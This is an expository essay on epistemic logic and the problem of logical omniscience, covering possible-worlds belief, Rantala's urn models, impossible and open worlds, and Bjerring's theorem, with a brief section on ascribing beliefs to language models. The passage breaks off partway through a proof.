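# Impossible worlds and other models of what bounded AI reasoners believe

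## The possible-worlds model of belief and the problem of logical omniscience

Epistemic logic is the part of philosophical logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Its modern form goes back to work by the philosopher G. H. von Wright in 1951 and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Economists and computer scientists now develop it alongside philosophers. In the standard model, to believe something is to rule out every possibility in which it is false, so a person who believes that it is raining has ruled out every possibility in which it is dry. The model is simple and has many uses, but it implies that anyone who fits it believes every truth of logic and everything that follows from what she already believes. This is called logical omniscience, and hardly anyone would accept it as a description of real thinkers.

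Real reasoners, including computer programs, have limited time and memory, so logicians have looked for models of belief that allow for an agent who has not yet worked something out, or has worked it out wrongly. These models also matter to AI safety researchers, because they talk about what an AI system believes, for instance when they ask whether it lied or made a mistake.

### Worlds, and belief as truth in all of them

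The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the model with the example of Zoe and her yard. The example uses two atomic sentences, whose inner structure the logic ignores. The sentence p is "there is a hen in the yard" and q is "there is a dog in the yard". Each is either true or false, so there are four combinations, and each combination is a possible world, which is a complete and logically consistent way things might be.

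| World | Hen (p) | Dog (q) | Does Zoe consider it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | yes |
| w2 | true | false | yes |
| w3 | false | true | no |
| w4 | false | false | no |

The last column comes from Zoe's situation. The hen always clucks, the dog never barks, and Zoe hears well but can't see the yard. She hears clucking, so she can rule out w3 and w4, but nothing she hears distinguishes w1 from w2.

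The computer scientists Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, build such a model from a set W of worlds, a subset W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible, and a function that fixes which atomic sentences are true in each world. Longer sentences get their truth values by the usual rules. ¬φ ("not φ") is true in a world where φ is not, φ∧ψ ("φ and ψ") is true where both parts are, and φ→ψ ("if φ then ψ") is false only where φ is true and ψ false. The rule for belief, with B φ for "the agent believes φ", is this:

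B φ is true exactly when φ is true in every world in W′.

Zoe believes p because it is true in both w1 and w2. She does not believe q, which is false in w2, or ¬q, which is false in w1, so she has no opinion about the dog. On this model, she also believes "there is a hen or a dog in the yard", because it is true in both worlds, even if she has never considered it.

Most of the literature uses K, for knowledge, in place of B. Knowledge has to be true, so the actual world must be among those the agent considers possible, but belief doesn't require this. If the clucking came from a loudspeaker and the yard was empty, the actual world would be w4, outside Zoe's set, and she would falsely believe that there was a hen. None of the arguments about omniscience depends on this difference between knowledge and belief.

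The usual logic of belief, KD45, takes its name from four axioms:

- K: B(φ→ψ) → (B φ → B ψ). Someone who believes a conditional and its "if" part believes its "then" part.
- D: ¬B(φ∧¬φ). Nobody believes a contradiction.
- 4: B φ → B B φ. Someone who believes φ believes that she believes it.
- 5: ¬B φ → B ¬B φ. Someone who does not believe φ believes that she does not.

The logic adds to these axioms the rule of generalisation, under which B φ is a theorem whenever φ is. Axiom D requires W′ to contain at least one world, because if W′ is empty, every sentence is trivially true throughout it and the agent believes everything, including contradictions. Philosophers have argued a good deal about axioms 4 and 5, which amount to perfect access to one's own mind. Hintikka accepted 4 but rejected the version of 5 for knowledge.

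A modeller who rejects D, 4 or 5 can drop them. In the more general version of the model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the set of worlds an agent considers possible may vary with the world she is in. Each of these axioms corresponds to a condition on how that set varies, and removing the condition removes the axiom. K and generalisation hold in every model of this kind, whatever the conditions, so a more careful choice of axioms about self-knowledge does not remove logical omniscience.

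### Why the agent believes all the consequences

Belief in this model is closed under implication, meaning that an agent who believes φ and φ→ψ also believes ψ. If she believes φ and φ→ψ, both are true in every world she considers possible. A true conditional with a true "if" part has a true "then" part, so ψ is also true in all of those worlds, which is what it means for her to believe ψ.

She also believes every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possible world and W′ contains only possible worlds.

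Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, call the general result full logical omniscience: an agent who believes every sentence in a set also believes any sentence ψ that the set entails. This holds however many steps a proof of ψ would take. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, notes that the agent knows every tautology, whatever its length and whatever her memory or the time she has to reason. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls it absurd that someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, knows all its theorems. Those would include theorems that no mathematician has thought of yet.

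The argument has two premises: an agent believes exactly what is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and those worlds obey the laws of logic. A model that avoids the conclusion has to change at least one of them.

### Forms of closure that come apart

"Logical omniscience" covers a family of conditions, and a repair may remove some of them and leave others standing. These are the ones that matter most:

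| Condition | If the agent believes | she also believes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in logical truths | anything or nothing | every logical truth |
| Closure under logical implication | φ, which entails ψ | ψ |
| Closure under logical equivalence | φ, which is true in exactly the same worlds as ψ | ψ |
| Closure under believed implication | φ, and also φ→ψ | ψ |
| Closure under conjunction | φ, and also ψ | φ∧ψ |

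Terminology varies between authors, and "closure under conjunction" can mislead because it has two meanings. Fagin and colleagues use it, as in the table, for combining beliefs in φ and in ψ into a belief in φ∧ψ. Jago uses it for the reverse step, from believing φ∧ψ to believing φ and believing ψ. The step Jago describes looks close to harmless, but combining beliefs does not, because an author can believe each sentence of her book and still decline to believe that the whole book is free of error.

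There are cases against even closure under logical equivalence, the seemingly modest requirement that an agent treat alike two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England, who reigned in the seventeenth century, could believe that England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to a longer sentence: England could avoid a war with France, and either it could avoid a nuclear war with France or it could not. The added part is a tautology, so it excludes no worlds. But William had no concept of a nuclear war, and more computing time would not have given him one, so it is odd to credit him with a belief about it.

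Some of the conditions entail others. For example, belief in all logical truths and closure under believed implication together entail closure under logical implication. If φ entails ψ, then φ→ψ is a logical truth, so the agent believes it, and if she also believes φ, she believes ψ by closure under believed implication. A theorist who gives up closure under logical implication must therefore give up at least one of the other two conditions.

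Other conditions are independent. Fagin and colleagues describe models, which they name after Richard Montague and Dana Scott, where any list of sets of worlds can represent an agent's beliefs. The agent believes φ if the set of worlds where φ is true is on her list. Equivalent sentences are true in the same set of worlds, so closure under equivalence still holds. Every other condition in the table can fail. For example, the list may contain the set for φ and the set for ψ but not the set where both are true.

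### A number that looks prime, and a conclusion not yet drawn

The number 2,491 is 47 × 53, but it looks prime. It is odd, does not end in 5, and is not divisible by 3, since its digits add up to 16. Someone who tries the primes in order will rule out fourteen of them, from 2 to 43, before reaching 47. With luck, they may notice sooner that 2,491 is 50² − 3², which factors into (50 − 3)(50 + 3).

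If arithmetic is the same in every possible world, then "2,491 is composite" is true in all of them, and the standard model implies that everybody believes it. The model therefore cannot represent a person who is unsure whether 2,491 is composite. A person who mistakenly believes that 2,491 is prime would have to consider possible only worlds in which it is prime. There are no such worlds, so her set would be empty, and by the rule for belief she would believe every sentence, including sentences unrelated to arithmetic.

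Denying that arithmetic is the same in every world would help a defender little, given Parikh's point, because the factorisation of 2,491 follows from the Peano axioms and anyone who believes those would still have to believe it. A subtler reply is that the person lacks information about which proposition the sentence "2,491 is prime" expresses. Soysal defends this kind of view in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, but names as its most pressing problem that it still ascribes too much mathematical knowledge as long as belief is closed under entailment. If a person knows what the digits and the word "prime" mean, the answer follows from her information, so closure implies that she already believes it.

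In the other case, which involves no mathematics, an agent believes A, B and A→(B→C) but has not concluded C. (Here A, B and C are ordinary sentences; the B that means belief always stands in front of another sentence.) Let A be "the museum closes on Mondays", B "today is Monday" and C "the museum is closed today". The agent is on her way to the museum because she has not concluded that it is closed today.

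Three atomic sentences give eight worlds. Her beliefs in A and B rule out all but two, which differ only in whether C is true. She also believes the conditional A→(B→C), which is false in the world where C is false, so that world is ruled out too. C is true in the one remaining world. On the standard model, she therefore believes that the museum is closed, and her walking there makes no sense.

People often believe A, B and A→(B→C) without believing C. They could infer B→C from A and A→(B→C), and then infer C from B and B→C. Closure under believed implication fails at the first step if they never infer B→C, and at the second if they infer B→C but go no further. A satisfactory model of belief should treat this case differently from failing to find the factors of 2,491, because inferring C takes only two easy steps, whereas finding the factors takes either a search or spotting a pattern.

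### Hintikka's defence

Hintikka saw the difficulty before his critics did. Early in *Knowledge and Belief*, he says that nobody may infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since the person may fail to see that it follows. He kept the rules but proposed reading them as rules about which statements a person can defend. Suppose someone says that she knows p and does not know whether q, and that an argument she would be willing to accept leads from p to q. Once she has heard the argument, she cannot reasonably keep saying that she does not know whether q. Hintikka called her original statement indefensible. He thought she would have reached q unaided if she had followed the consequences of what she knew far enough.

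The idea fits the example of 2,491 fairly well. A person who says "I can't tell whether it is prime" is not being irrational, but she has to withdraw the remark when someone shows her that it equals 47 × 53. On this reading, the logic describes what people are committed to, so an unfinished calculation is not a counterexample to it.

Jago argues that the defence fails. Taken literally, Hintikka's explanation implies that, in the logic, knowing some premises entails knowing q exactly when the agent would accept some argument from the premises to q. This is false in both directions. Almost anybody will accept, with little or no argument, that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once. But that is not a truth of logic, so nothing in Hintikka's system implies that the agent knows it. The system also implies that people know consequences that no argument would bring them to accept.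 Some of these consequences are sentences too long for any physical creature to parse. And an intuitionist, who does not accept certain steps of classical proof, will reject some arguments that the system counts as valid.

The obvious fix is to ignore what the agent would accept and require only that a logical proof exists. This makes the biconditional true but, as Jago points out, trivial. It amounts to the claim that the proof rules match the semantics, and gives no reason why a person who knows p should count as knowing whatever p entails. Jago credits Roderick Chisholm with first noticing this circularity, in 1963. Max Hocutt made the point more sharply in 1972, writing that the result is "merely logic applied to the propositional contents" of knowledge claims.

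This objection to Hintikka's justification seems right, but it does not rule out a more modest use of the same logic, to model what are usually called implicit beliefs. An agent's implicit beliefs are whatever follows from her information, whether or not she has worked it out. Her explicit beliefs are those she holds in a form she can use now. The woman on her way to the museum believes implicitly, but not explicitly, that it is closed. Jago grants that Hintikka's system can serve as a theory of implicit knowledge, or of the knowledge of superhuman reasoners, but he adds, following the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, that we would still lack a logic of explicit knowledge. Hintikka himself later called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" and kept the possible-worlds approach by adding impossible worlds (Hintikka 1989, a reprint of a 1975 paper).

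### Where the idealisation does no harm

Much work needs only implicit belief. Fagin and colleagues mostly study systems of communicating processors, where the designer ascribes knowledge from outside. A processor "knows" that a message has arrived if the message has arrived in every state of the system compatible with the processor's own state. The processor never computes this knowledge or has to answer questions about it. Fagin and colleagues even say it is useful to ascribe knowledge to wires, which is reasonable because knowledge in this sense doesn't require a wire to draw conclusions.

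A problem can also stipulate perfect reasoning, as does the muddy children puzzle that opens the same book. Some children in a group have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if she is muddy herself. If two are muddy, each sees one muddy forehead and says no the first time. Each then realizes that she must be muddy too, because the other would have said yes if she had seen no mud. Both therefore say yes the second time. In general, k muddy children say yes at the k-th question. The argument requires every child to reason perfectly and to rely on the others doing so. The puzzle stipulates this, but real six-year-olds would probably not reason this way if ten of them were muddy.

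The standard model causes problems when the outcome depends on what the agent has worked out. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a winning strategy, although the rules settle it. Halpern and Pucella give the example of codes that are secure only because an eavesdropper who knows the product of two large primes cannot find the primes themselves. In a toy version, 2,491 would be public and its factors, 47 and 53, would be secret. An omniscient eavesdropper would already know the primes, so every such code would count as insecure in the standard model. Halpern and Pucella also mention distributed computing, where acting optimally can require knowledge that no fast algorithm is likely to deliver.

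Lack of computing power is only one reason why agents are not logically omniscient. Fagin and colleagues point out that people also reason badly, or refuse to admit what follows from their views. An agent may also not know a rule it needs. A student might know that x + a = b and not conclude that x = b − a, because nobody has taught him that he can subtract the same quantity from both sides. More time to think would not help him, but teaching him the rule might. The remedies for these failures differ so much that it would be surprising if one formal device modelled them all.

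### What this has to do with neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training rather than by hand. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and carry out tasks. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing a particular input. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before answering, using many successive forward passes. A probe is a small separate model trained to read information from the activations.

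A language model is like the wire in some ways and like the woman on her way to the museum in others. Researchers can ascribe information to it with a probe, without asking whether the network can use that information. But people also ask language models questions and act on the answers, so it matters what the model has worked out. Suppose a language model immediately answers that 2,491 is prime but, when told to write out the divisions first, answers that it is composite. On the possible-worlds model of belief, it believed all along that the number was composite, so its first answer contradicted its own belief. That looks like a lie, but the language model may just not have finished the arithmetic. Telling the two apart requires an account of what a machine with limited computation can be said to believe.

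## How impossible worlds represent limited belief

In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, published thirteen years after *Knowledge and Belief*, Hintikka (1975) kept the rule for belief but changed the worlds it applies to. He thought people usually assumed, without noticing, that every world an agent considers possible is logically possible.

Jago points out that mathematicians clearly learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This answers a possible defence of logical omniscience, that deduction never tells anybody anything new because the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion. Hintikka changed the worlds because people cannot follow the consequences of what they know forever, so they have to allow for options that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. The set W′ of worlds that an agent considers possible then includes every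 world she has not yet ruled out, even impossible ones.

Hintikka also wanted to explain what such an option could be, and he took his explanation from the logician Veikko Rantala, whose paper comes directly before his in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*.

### Drawing from an urn that changes

First-order logic adds the quantifiers ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("for some x") to "not", "and" and "if". In *Urn models*, Rantala (1975) treated a quantifier as a draw from an urn that holds everything there is. As in probability problems, it matters whether what is drawn goes back into the urn before the next draw.

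Suppose that an urn holds two balls: a, which is red, and b, which is blue. Write Fx for "x is red" and consider this sentence:

∀y(∀xFx → Fy)

The statement "for any ball, if all the balls are red, then that ball is red" is a trivial truth of logic, but *A Sequent Calculus for Urn Logic* (French, 2015) shows how it can come out false.

Rantala used a game between two players, one defending the sentence and the other attacking it. The attacker makes the draw for "every" and the defender makes it for "some". When the sentence is an "or", the defender picks which half to defend, and at a "not" the players swap roles. The sentence is true if its defender can win whatever the attacker does. Since "if φ then ψ" amounts to "not φ, or ψ", the game for the sentence about the balls goes like this:

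1. The attacker draws a ball for y. Drawing a would hand the defender a win, because a is red, so he draws b.
2. The defender has to maintain either that b is red or that not all the balls are red. The first is hopeless, so she chooses the second.
3. The "not" swaps the roles, so it is now her turn to draw, and she needs a ball that is not red.

If b has gone back into the urn, she draws it and wins. But if each ball stays out for one turn after someone draws it, only a is left, so she has to draw a red ball and loses. The sentence is false in this urn, though it is true in every possible world. The balls keep their colours, and only the range of "all the balls" changes, halfway through the sentence.

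In Rantala's models, the contents of the urn may shrink and grow between draws, as long as the first draw is from a full urn and the urn never becomes empty. The depth of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another, which is also the largest number of draws its game can need. "Some ball is red" has depth 1, so it keeps its ordinary truth value, because its game needs only the first draw. The sentence about the balls has depth 2, so its truth value can differ from the ordinary one, because the urn may change before the second draw.

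More generally, if every sequence of d balls, including those with repetitions, can still come out in the first d draws, then every sentence of depth d or less has its ordinary truth value. A modeller can therefore choose the depth up to which an urn behaves like an ordinary one. For example, suppose the first two draws are from a full urn, but the ball drawn second is left out of the third draw. The sentence about the balls is then true again, and only sentences with at least three nested quantifiers can differ from their ordinary truth values. Putting an idle ∀z in front of the same sentence makes it false.

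Hintikka used the number d to measure an agent's logical competence. The worlds the agent considers possible are all urns that look ordinary up to depth d, though some may behave oddly at greater depths. Only the fully ordinary urns count in determining logical truth. An agent must believe the sentence about the balls if d = 2, but not if d = 1. Hintikka argued that to spell out for herself what a sentence of depth d means, an agent has to consider d draws, and that no rule of logic requires her to consider longer sequences.

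This gives a precise sense in which a world can be impossible without looking impossible, but it models limited belief badly in both examples from the previous section. The woman on her way to the museum believes A, B and A→(B→C) but has not concluded C, "the museum is closed today". These sentences contain no quantifiers, so evaluating them involves no draws from the urn. As Jago points out, Rantala proved that every tautology of propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if") is true in every urn model. So belief in this model is still closed under propositional logic, and the woman counts as believing that the museum is closed.

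The number 2,491 is also a problem, because depth doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones. To say that 2,491 is composite is to say that there are numbers x and y, both greater than 1, whose product is 2,491. That sentence has depth 2, but so does the corresponding sentence about 4 or about a number with a thousand digits. If an agent has competence 2 and every product is correct in all her worlds, she therefore knows of every composite number that it is composite.

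Jago has a related objection. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem of depth n. If this shows that her competence is at least n, she must believe every consequence of depth n − 1 of what she knew before, including consequences unrelated to her theorem. If it does not show this, it is hard to see how d is related to competence.

Mendonça (2022), in *Game Semantics, Quantifiers and Logical Omniscience*, thinks that urn models require too little of a reasoner. If the urn's contents can change without limit, a reasoner has to know almost no truths about "every" and "some", not even the sentence about the balls, which anybody who understands "every" knows. Mendonça therefore requires that anything already drawn from the urn stay available. The defender can then draw b a second time, which makes the sentence true again. This seems a real improvement, but it applies only to quantifiers and does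 not help with the museum case.

### Worlds as lists of sentences

Rantala published a much more general device in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes. It drops the urns and lets an impossible world make true any sentences at all. In a simple version for one agent, a model consists of:

- a set W of possible worlds, with a function that fixes which atomic sentences are true in each;
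- a set I of impossible worlds, each with a list of sentences, which may be any set of sentences whatever;
- a set W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible, which may include members of W, of I, or of both.

The rules for truth are these:

- At a world in W, the connectives ¬, ∧ and → follow their usual rules, and B φ is true exactly when φ is true at every world in W′.
- At a world in I, a sentence is true exactly when it is on that world's list.
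- A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true at every possible world of every model, and φ entails ψ exactly when ψ is true at every possible world where φ is, again in every model.

At an impossible world, a compound sentence is treated as atomic, so its truth doesn't depend on the truth of its parts. φ∧ψ may be true there when φ is not, or φ may be true when φ∧ψ is not. Logical truth depends only on the possible worlds, so adding impossible worlds can change what the agent believes but not ordinary logic.

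The museum example needs only one possible world and one impossible world. Let w be a possible world where A, B and C are all true, and let i be an impossible world whose list contains only A, B and A→(B→C). The woman considers both worlds possible, and she believes whatever is true in both. Everything on the list of i is also true at w, so she believes those three sentences and nothing else. She does not believe C, so her walk to the museum makes sense.

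This small model breaks every form of closure that the previous section distinguished.

| Condition | She believes | She does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in logical truths | | A→A |
| Closure under logical implication | A | C→A, which A entails |
| Closure under logical equivalence | A | ¬¬A |
| Closure under believed implication | A, and also A→(B→C) | B→C |
| Closure under conjunction | A, and also B | A∧B |

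A modeller can also show how far the agent has reasoned. If the list for i includes B→C but not C, she has made the first inference but not the second. If it also includes C, she has made both, so she goes home.

The arithmetical case needs a few more worlds. Suppose someone has two numbers to test, 2,491 and 2,479 (37 × 67). The arithmetic is correct in every possible world, so one possible world can represent them all.

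| World | Kind | 2,491 | 2,479 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | possible | composite | composite |
| i1 | impossible | prime | composite |
| i2 | impossible | composite | prime |
| i3 | impossible | prime | prime |

At the start she considers all four worlds possible, so she has no opinion about either number. Then she finds that 2,491 is 47 × 53, which rules out i1 and i3. In both remaining worlds 2,491 is composite, so she believes that it is. But those worlds differ on whether 2,479 is composite, so she still has no opinion about that. The philosopher Max Cresswell, whom Jago quotes, observed in 1973 that a mathematician can discover one mathematical truth without discovering all of them. In a model with only possible worlds, she would already believe every mathematical truth and so could not discover any.

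The same worlds can represent a mistaken belief. Someone who believes that 2,491 is prime considers only i1 and i3 possible. In the standard model, her set of worlds is empty, so she believes every sentence. With impossible worlds, she believes only what is on both lists, so her arithmetic mistake need not affect her beliefs about the weather. Every world in her set is impossible, and this is also true for anyone whose beliefs contradict one another. If W′ contained a possible world, all of the person's beliefs would be true there, so they would be consistent.

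### Putting a rule back

Belief is not in general closed under any rule of inference, but a modeller can restore closure under a particular rule by restricting the lists. Suppose she admits only impossible worlds whose lists are closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ→ψ to ψ. If an agent believes φ and φ→ψ, both are true at every world in W′. Then ψ is also true at every world in W′, by the usual rule for → at the possible worlds and by the restriction at the impossible ones. So the agent believes ψ, and belief is again closed under believed implication. The agent still need not believe every logical truth, because an empty list satisfies the restriction, and an agent who considers a world with an empty list possible believes nothing.

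The modeller cannot use this restriction to require only one easy inference, though. In the museum model, the list of i contains A, B and A→(B→C), so it must now contain B→C, and therefore C too. A long enough chain of conditionals would force thousands of inferences in the same way.

Another restriction, from Hector Levesque's 1984 logic of belief, allows worlds where a sentence is both true and false, or neither, but requires "and" and "or" to behave normally. Belief is then closed under a logic weaker than the classical one. Jago objects that agents still have beliefs that nobody would ascribe to them. Suppose a woman believes that today is Monday, and also that either today is not Monday or the museum is closed. At every world of this kind where both beliefs are true, either the museum is closed or today both is and is not Monday, so she believes that disjunction too. Almost anyone who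 believed it would conclude that the museum was closed, but on this model she can believe it without drawing that conclusion.

Jago concludes that a modeller must also admit worlds whose truths are closed under no rule except the inference from φ to φ. No world can break that inference, because its list of truths would have to both contain φ and not contain it. The philosopher Graham Priest calls these open worlds, and Rantala's impossible worlds of 1982 are of this kind. Priest supports open worlds with the principle that, for any two different sentences, there is a world where the first is true and the second is not. This breaks every rule with a single premise, such as the step from φ∧ψ to φ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not break rules that need two premises, such as the step from φ and ψ to φ∧ψ. A principle strong enough to break those as well is hardly more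 than a statement that every list is allowed. Rantala's definition does not have this gap because it already allows every list.

### What an impossible world is

Philosophers disagree about what impossible worlds are. Many treat them as sets of sentences, or as other abstract objects that represent how things could not be. Takashi Yagisawa argued in 1988 that they are concrete and as real as our own world, so that contradictions really occur somewhere. Priest holds that they are objects that do not exist, and others treat talk of worlds as a useful fiction. A modeller can use the definition above without choosing between these views, because it requires only a list for each world. But two proposals do affect which beliefs the model assigns to each reasoner.

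Cresswell held that nothing impossible happens at a nonclassical world; the words "and" and "not" just mean something different there. He said that reinterpreting the symbols doesn't show how a contradiction could be true, just as calling birds "pigs" doesn't show how pigs could fly. Jago replies that this is the wrong sort of world for explaining ignorance. First-year logic students can easily tell whether someone is using "and" in the classical way, so they could rule out every world where people use it differently. They would then know all the tautologies, but they don't. Someone who isn't sure whether 2,491 is prime hasn't ruled out a world where it is prime in the ordinary sense of the word.

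The other proposal, by Francesco Berto, treats possible worlds as concrete and builds impossible ones out of them. It represents each atomic sentence by the set of possible worlds where that sentence is true, and an impossible world is a collection built from such sets. This avoids real contradictions but loses some distinctions. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for Venus, so "Hesperus is the second planet from the sun" and "Phosphorus is the second planet from the sun" correspond to the same set, and no impossible world can contain one without the other. Yet a person could easily believe only one of them, which is a good reason to let the lists consist of sentences when modelling belief.

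### Is it only a list of sentences?

Jago gives a short argument for suspecting that worlds contribute nothing if a world can be any list of sentences. An agent believes exactly the sentences that are true in every world in W′. Since any set of sentences will do as a list, some open world has this set as its list. Replacing W′ with that one world does not change what she believes. We can then drop the world and keep the list, so that she believes φ exactly when φ is on her list. This rule is much simpler and gives the same answers.

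Logicians already had models that only list an agent's beliefs, and many disliked them. Jago quotes a complaint from *Reasoning About Knowledge* that such models represent knowledge without modelling it, and that we learn little about knowledge by studying them. If Jago's argument is right, the complaint applies equally to open worlds.

One defence is that W′ can vary from world to world, and that conditions on how it varies give principles such as "whoever believes φ believes that she believes it". Jago finds this unconvincing, because anyone who wants that principle can impose it on a list directly, by requiring that B φ be on the list whenever φ is. And a theorist who rejects omniscience because people have limited minds will probably not want perfect self-knowledge either.

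A better defence is that Jago's replacement preserves what an agent believes at a given moment, but not how her beliefs change when she learns something. The person testing 2,491 and 2,479 has the same beliefs as a second person whose set W′ contains just one open world, which lists exactly the sentences true in all four of the first person's worlds. Neither has an opinion about either number. Now both learn that 2,491 is composite, so they discard every world where that sentence is not true. The first person keeps w and i2 and gains one new belief about the two numbers. The second person's only world does not list the sentence, so she discards it and has no worlds left. By the rule for belief, she now believes everything.

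Learning one thing often brings other beliefs with it, so adding the learned sentence to a list of beliefs is not always enough. Suppose a friend has bet the first person a dinner that 2,491 is prime, and that "my friend owes me a dinner" is true in w and i2 but not in i1 or i3. When the first person finds the factors, she comes to believe that she has won a dinner, with no further adjustment to the model. If the modeller thinks she would overlook the bet, he can add an impossible world where 2,491 is composite and nobody owes her anything. So W′ records which conclusions she would draw from a piece of news, whereas the list needs a separate rule for that.

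This reply also keeps an attractive idea from Hintikka's original picture, that learning means ruling out alternatives, and extends it to deduction. If a model has only possible worlds, a proof rules out nothing, because its conclusion is already true in every world where the premises are true. Adding impossible worlds means that an agent who divides 2,491 by 47 can rule out worlds where the answer isn't 53. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of this kind by Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper (2019), in which an agent discards impossible worlds as she reasons, up to a certain number of steps.

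The reply answers the claim that worlds and lists are interchangeable, but it leaves the modeller a great deal of freedom. Rantala's definition allows her to choose lists on which anyone who factors 2,491 comes to believe that it is raining. Jago accepts that open worlds are useful only if the model takes account of how far the agent can reason. He suggests that an agent should not consider a world possible if she could find an explicit contradiction in it with the resources she has. Almost any agent would then have to rule out a world whose list contains both "today is Monday" and "today is not Monday", but she could keep a world where 2,491 is prime until she had reason to try dividing it by 47.

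## Which impossible worlds to admit

If any list of sentences counts as a world, a modeller can describe someone who believes that it is raining and cold but does not believe that it is raining. Requiring every world to obey the laws of logic limits the modeller to logically omniscient agents. Most people are somewhere in between, missing remote consequences of their beliefs but drawing the obvious ones, at least when they are paying attention.

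Bjerring (2010), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, calls such people moderately ideal agents. He looked for a set of worlds that would fit them and concluded that one was hard, if not impossible, to find. *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, also by Bjerring, quotes a letter to Priest in which the philosopher David Lewis described the same difficulty. Lewis wrote that he reasoned about subtly impossible situations and rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but did not understand how to tell the two apart.

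### Worlds closed under a weaker logic

One compromise is to make impossible worlds obey a logic weaker than classical logic. Levesque's worlds do this, and so do the models of paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Agents are still omniscient with respect to the weaker logic, because if every world an agent considers possible is closed under some logic L, so are her beliefs.

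This might be tolerable if L contained only easy inferences, but many easy inferences together can make a hard one. Many paraconsistent logics keep the usual rules for "and" and "or". Suppose a woman has thirty friends and believes of each one that he is in London or Paris. Those rules imply that she also believes a single disjunction listing every way of distributing the thirty friends between the two cities. It has 2³⁰ parts, more than a billion, so she could not read it in a lifetime.

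Jago, in *Are Impossible Worlds Trivial?*, adds that the choice of rules looks arbitrary. Paraconsistent logic gives up modus ponens but keeps the inference from A∧B to A, so on this account people can learn something from modus ponens but never from that inference. Yet modus ponens is as central to the meaning of "if" as the inference from A∧B to A is to the meaning of "and". He also objects that if such worlds settle every sentence as true or false, the impossible ones make some sentence both. No rational person thinks things might be like that, but removing these worlds leaves only the possible ones, which brings back logical omniscience.

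Jago extends this point about meaning to argue that any set of sentences should count as a world. If knowledge were closed under the rules for one connective, he argues, that could only be due to what the connective means and what knowledge is. The rules for every other connective are related to its meaning in the same way, so knowledge would be closed under those rules too, and so under all of classical logic. But nobody knows everything that follows from what they know, so knowledge isn't closed under the rules for any connective.

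The weak point is "only because", but questioning it does not save the compromise. A rule might hold for an agent because she finds it easy, and some rules are easier than others. Taking a conjunction apart, for example, needs one premise, while modus ponens needs two. Closure, however, has no exceptions, and nobody can take apart a conjunction of a million sentences.

### Blatant and subtle inconsistency

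The modeller therefore wants worlds whose contradictions a competent reasoner could miss. Bjerring made this precise for propositional logic. All his worlds, including the possible ones, are sets of sentences. The only basic connectives are ¬ and →, and the others are abbreviations (A∧B is short for ¬(A→¬B)). He writes about knowledge, but his argument works equally well for belief.

Bjerring's moderately ideal agent knows the ordinary rules of inference and can always take one step. If she knows (A∧B)∧C, she also knows C, but she may not know A, which is two steps away. Taken literally, always being able to take one step would make her omniscient, because she could keep going. Bjerring avoids this by counting steps from the knowledge she starts with. His model describes her over the short time it takes to apply a rule once.

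He then defines two kinds of inconsistency:

- A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a rule leads from it to a pair of sentences A and ¬A.
- A set of sentences is subtly inconsistent if it is inconsistent but not blatantly so.

The set {A, A→B, ¬B} is blatantly inconsistent, because one use of modus ponens gives B. The museum example gives a subtly inconsistent set:

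{A, B, A→(B→C), ¬C}

Here the museum closes on Mondays and today is Monday, yet it is not closed. Inferring that the museum is closed takes two uses of modus ponens, so the contradiction is two steps away.

Length does not matter on this definition, so "A and not A" is blatant even if A fills a page. Bjerring lets his agent infer both conjuncts from a conjunction in one step, and likewise both A and ¬B from ¬(A→B). He would also accept a definition that allowed two or three steps.

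### Bjerring's theorem

A world is maximal if, for every sentence A, it contains either A or ¬A. A world that is not maximal is partial. Bjerring's theorem says that no collection of worlds satisfies all of these conditions:

- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- All of the worlds are maximal.
- None of the worlds is blatantly inconsistent.

In other words, a maximal world that is inconsistent at all is blatantly inconsistent.

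The museum set shows how this happens. On its own, the set is only subtly inconsistent, but it is not a maximal world because it contains neither B→C ("if today is Monday, the museum is closed today") nor its negation. A maximal world that includes the set must contain at least one of them.

- If the world contains B→C, then B and B→C give C in one step, which contradicts ¬C.
- If the world contains ¬(B→C), then A and A→(B→C) give B→C in one step, which contradicts ¬(B→C).

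Either way, the contradiction that was two steps away is now one step away.

For the general proof, let w be any maximal world that is not blatantly inconsistent. It is enough to show that w is consistent. (Bjerring starts from an inconsistent world and argues in the other direction, but the steps are the same.)

1. ¬A is in w exactly when A is not. Maximality puts at least one of them in w, and both together would be a blatant inconsistency.
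2. If A→B is in w, then either A is not in w or B is. Otherwise w would contain A, A→B and, by step 1, ¬B. One use of modus ponens would then give a contradiction.
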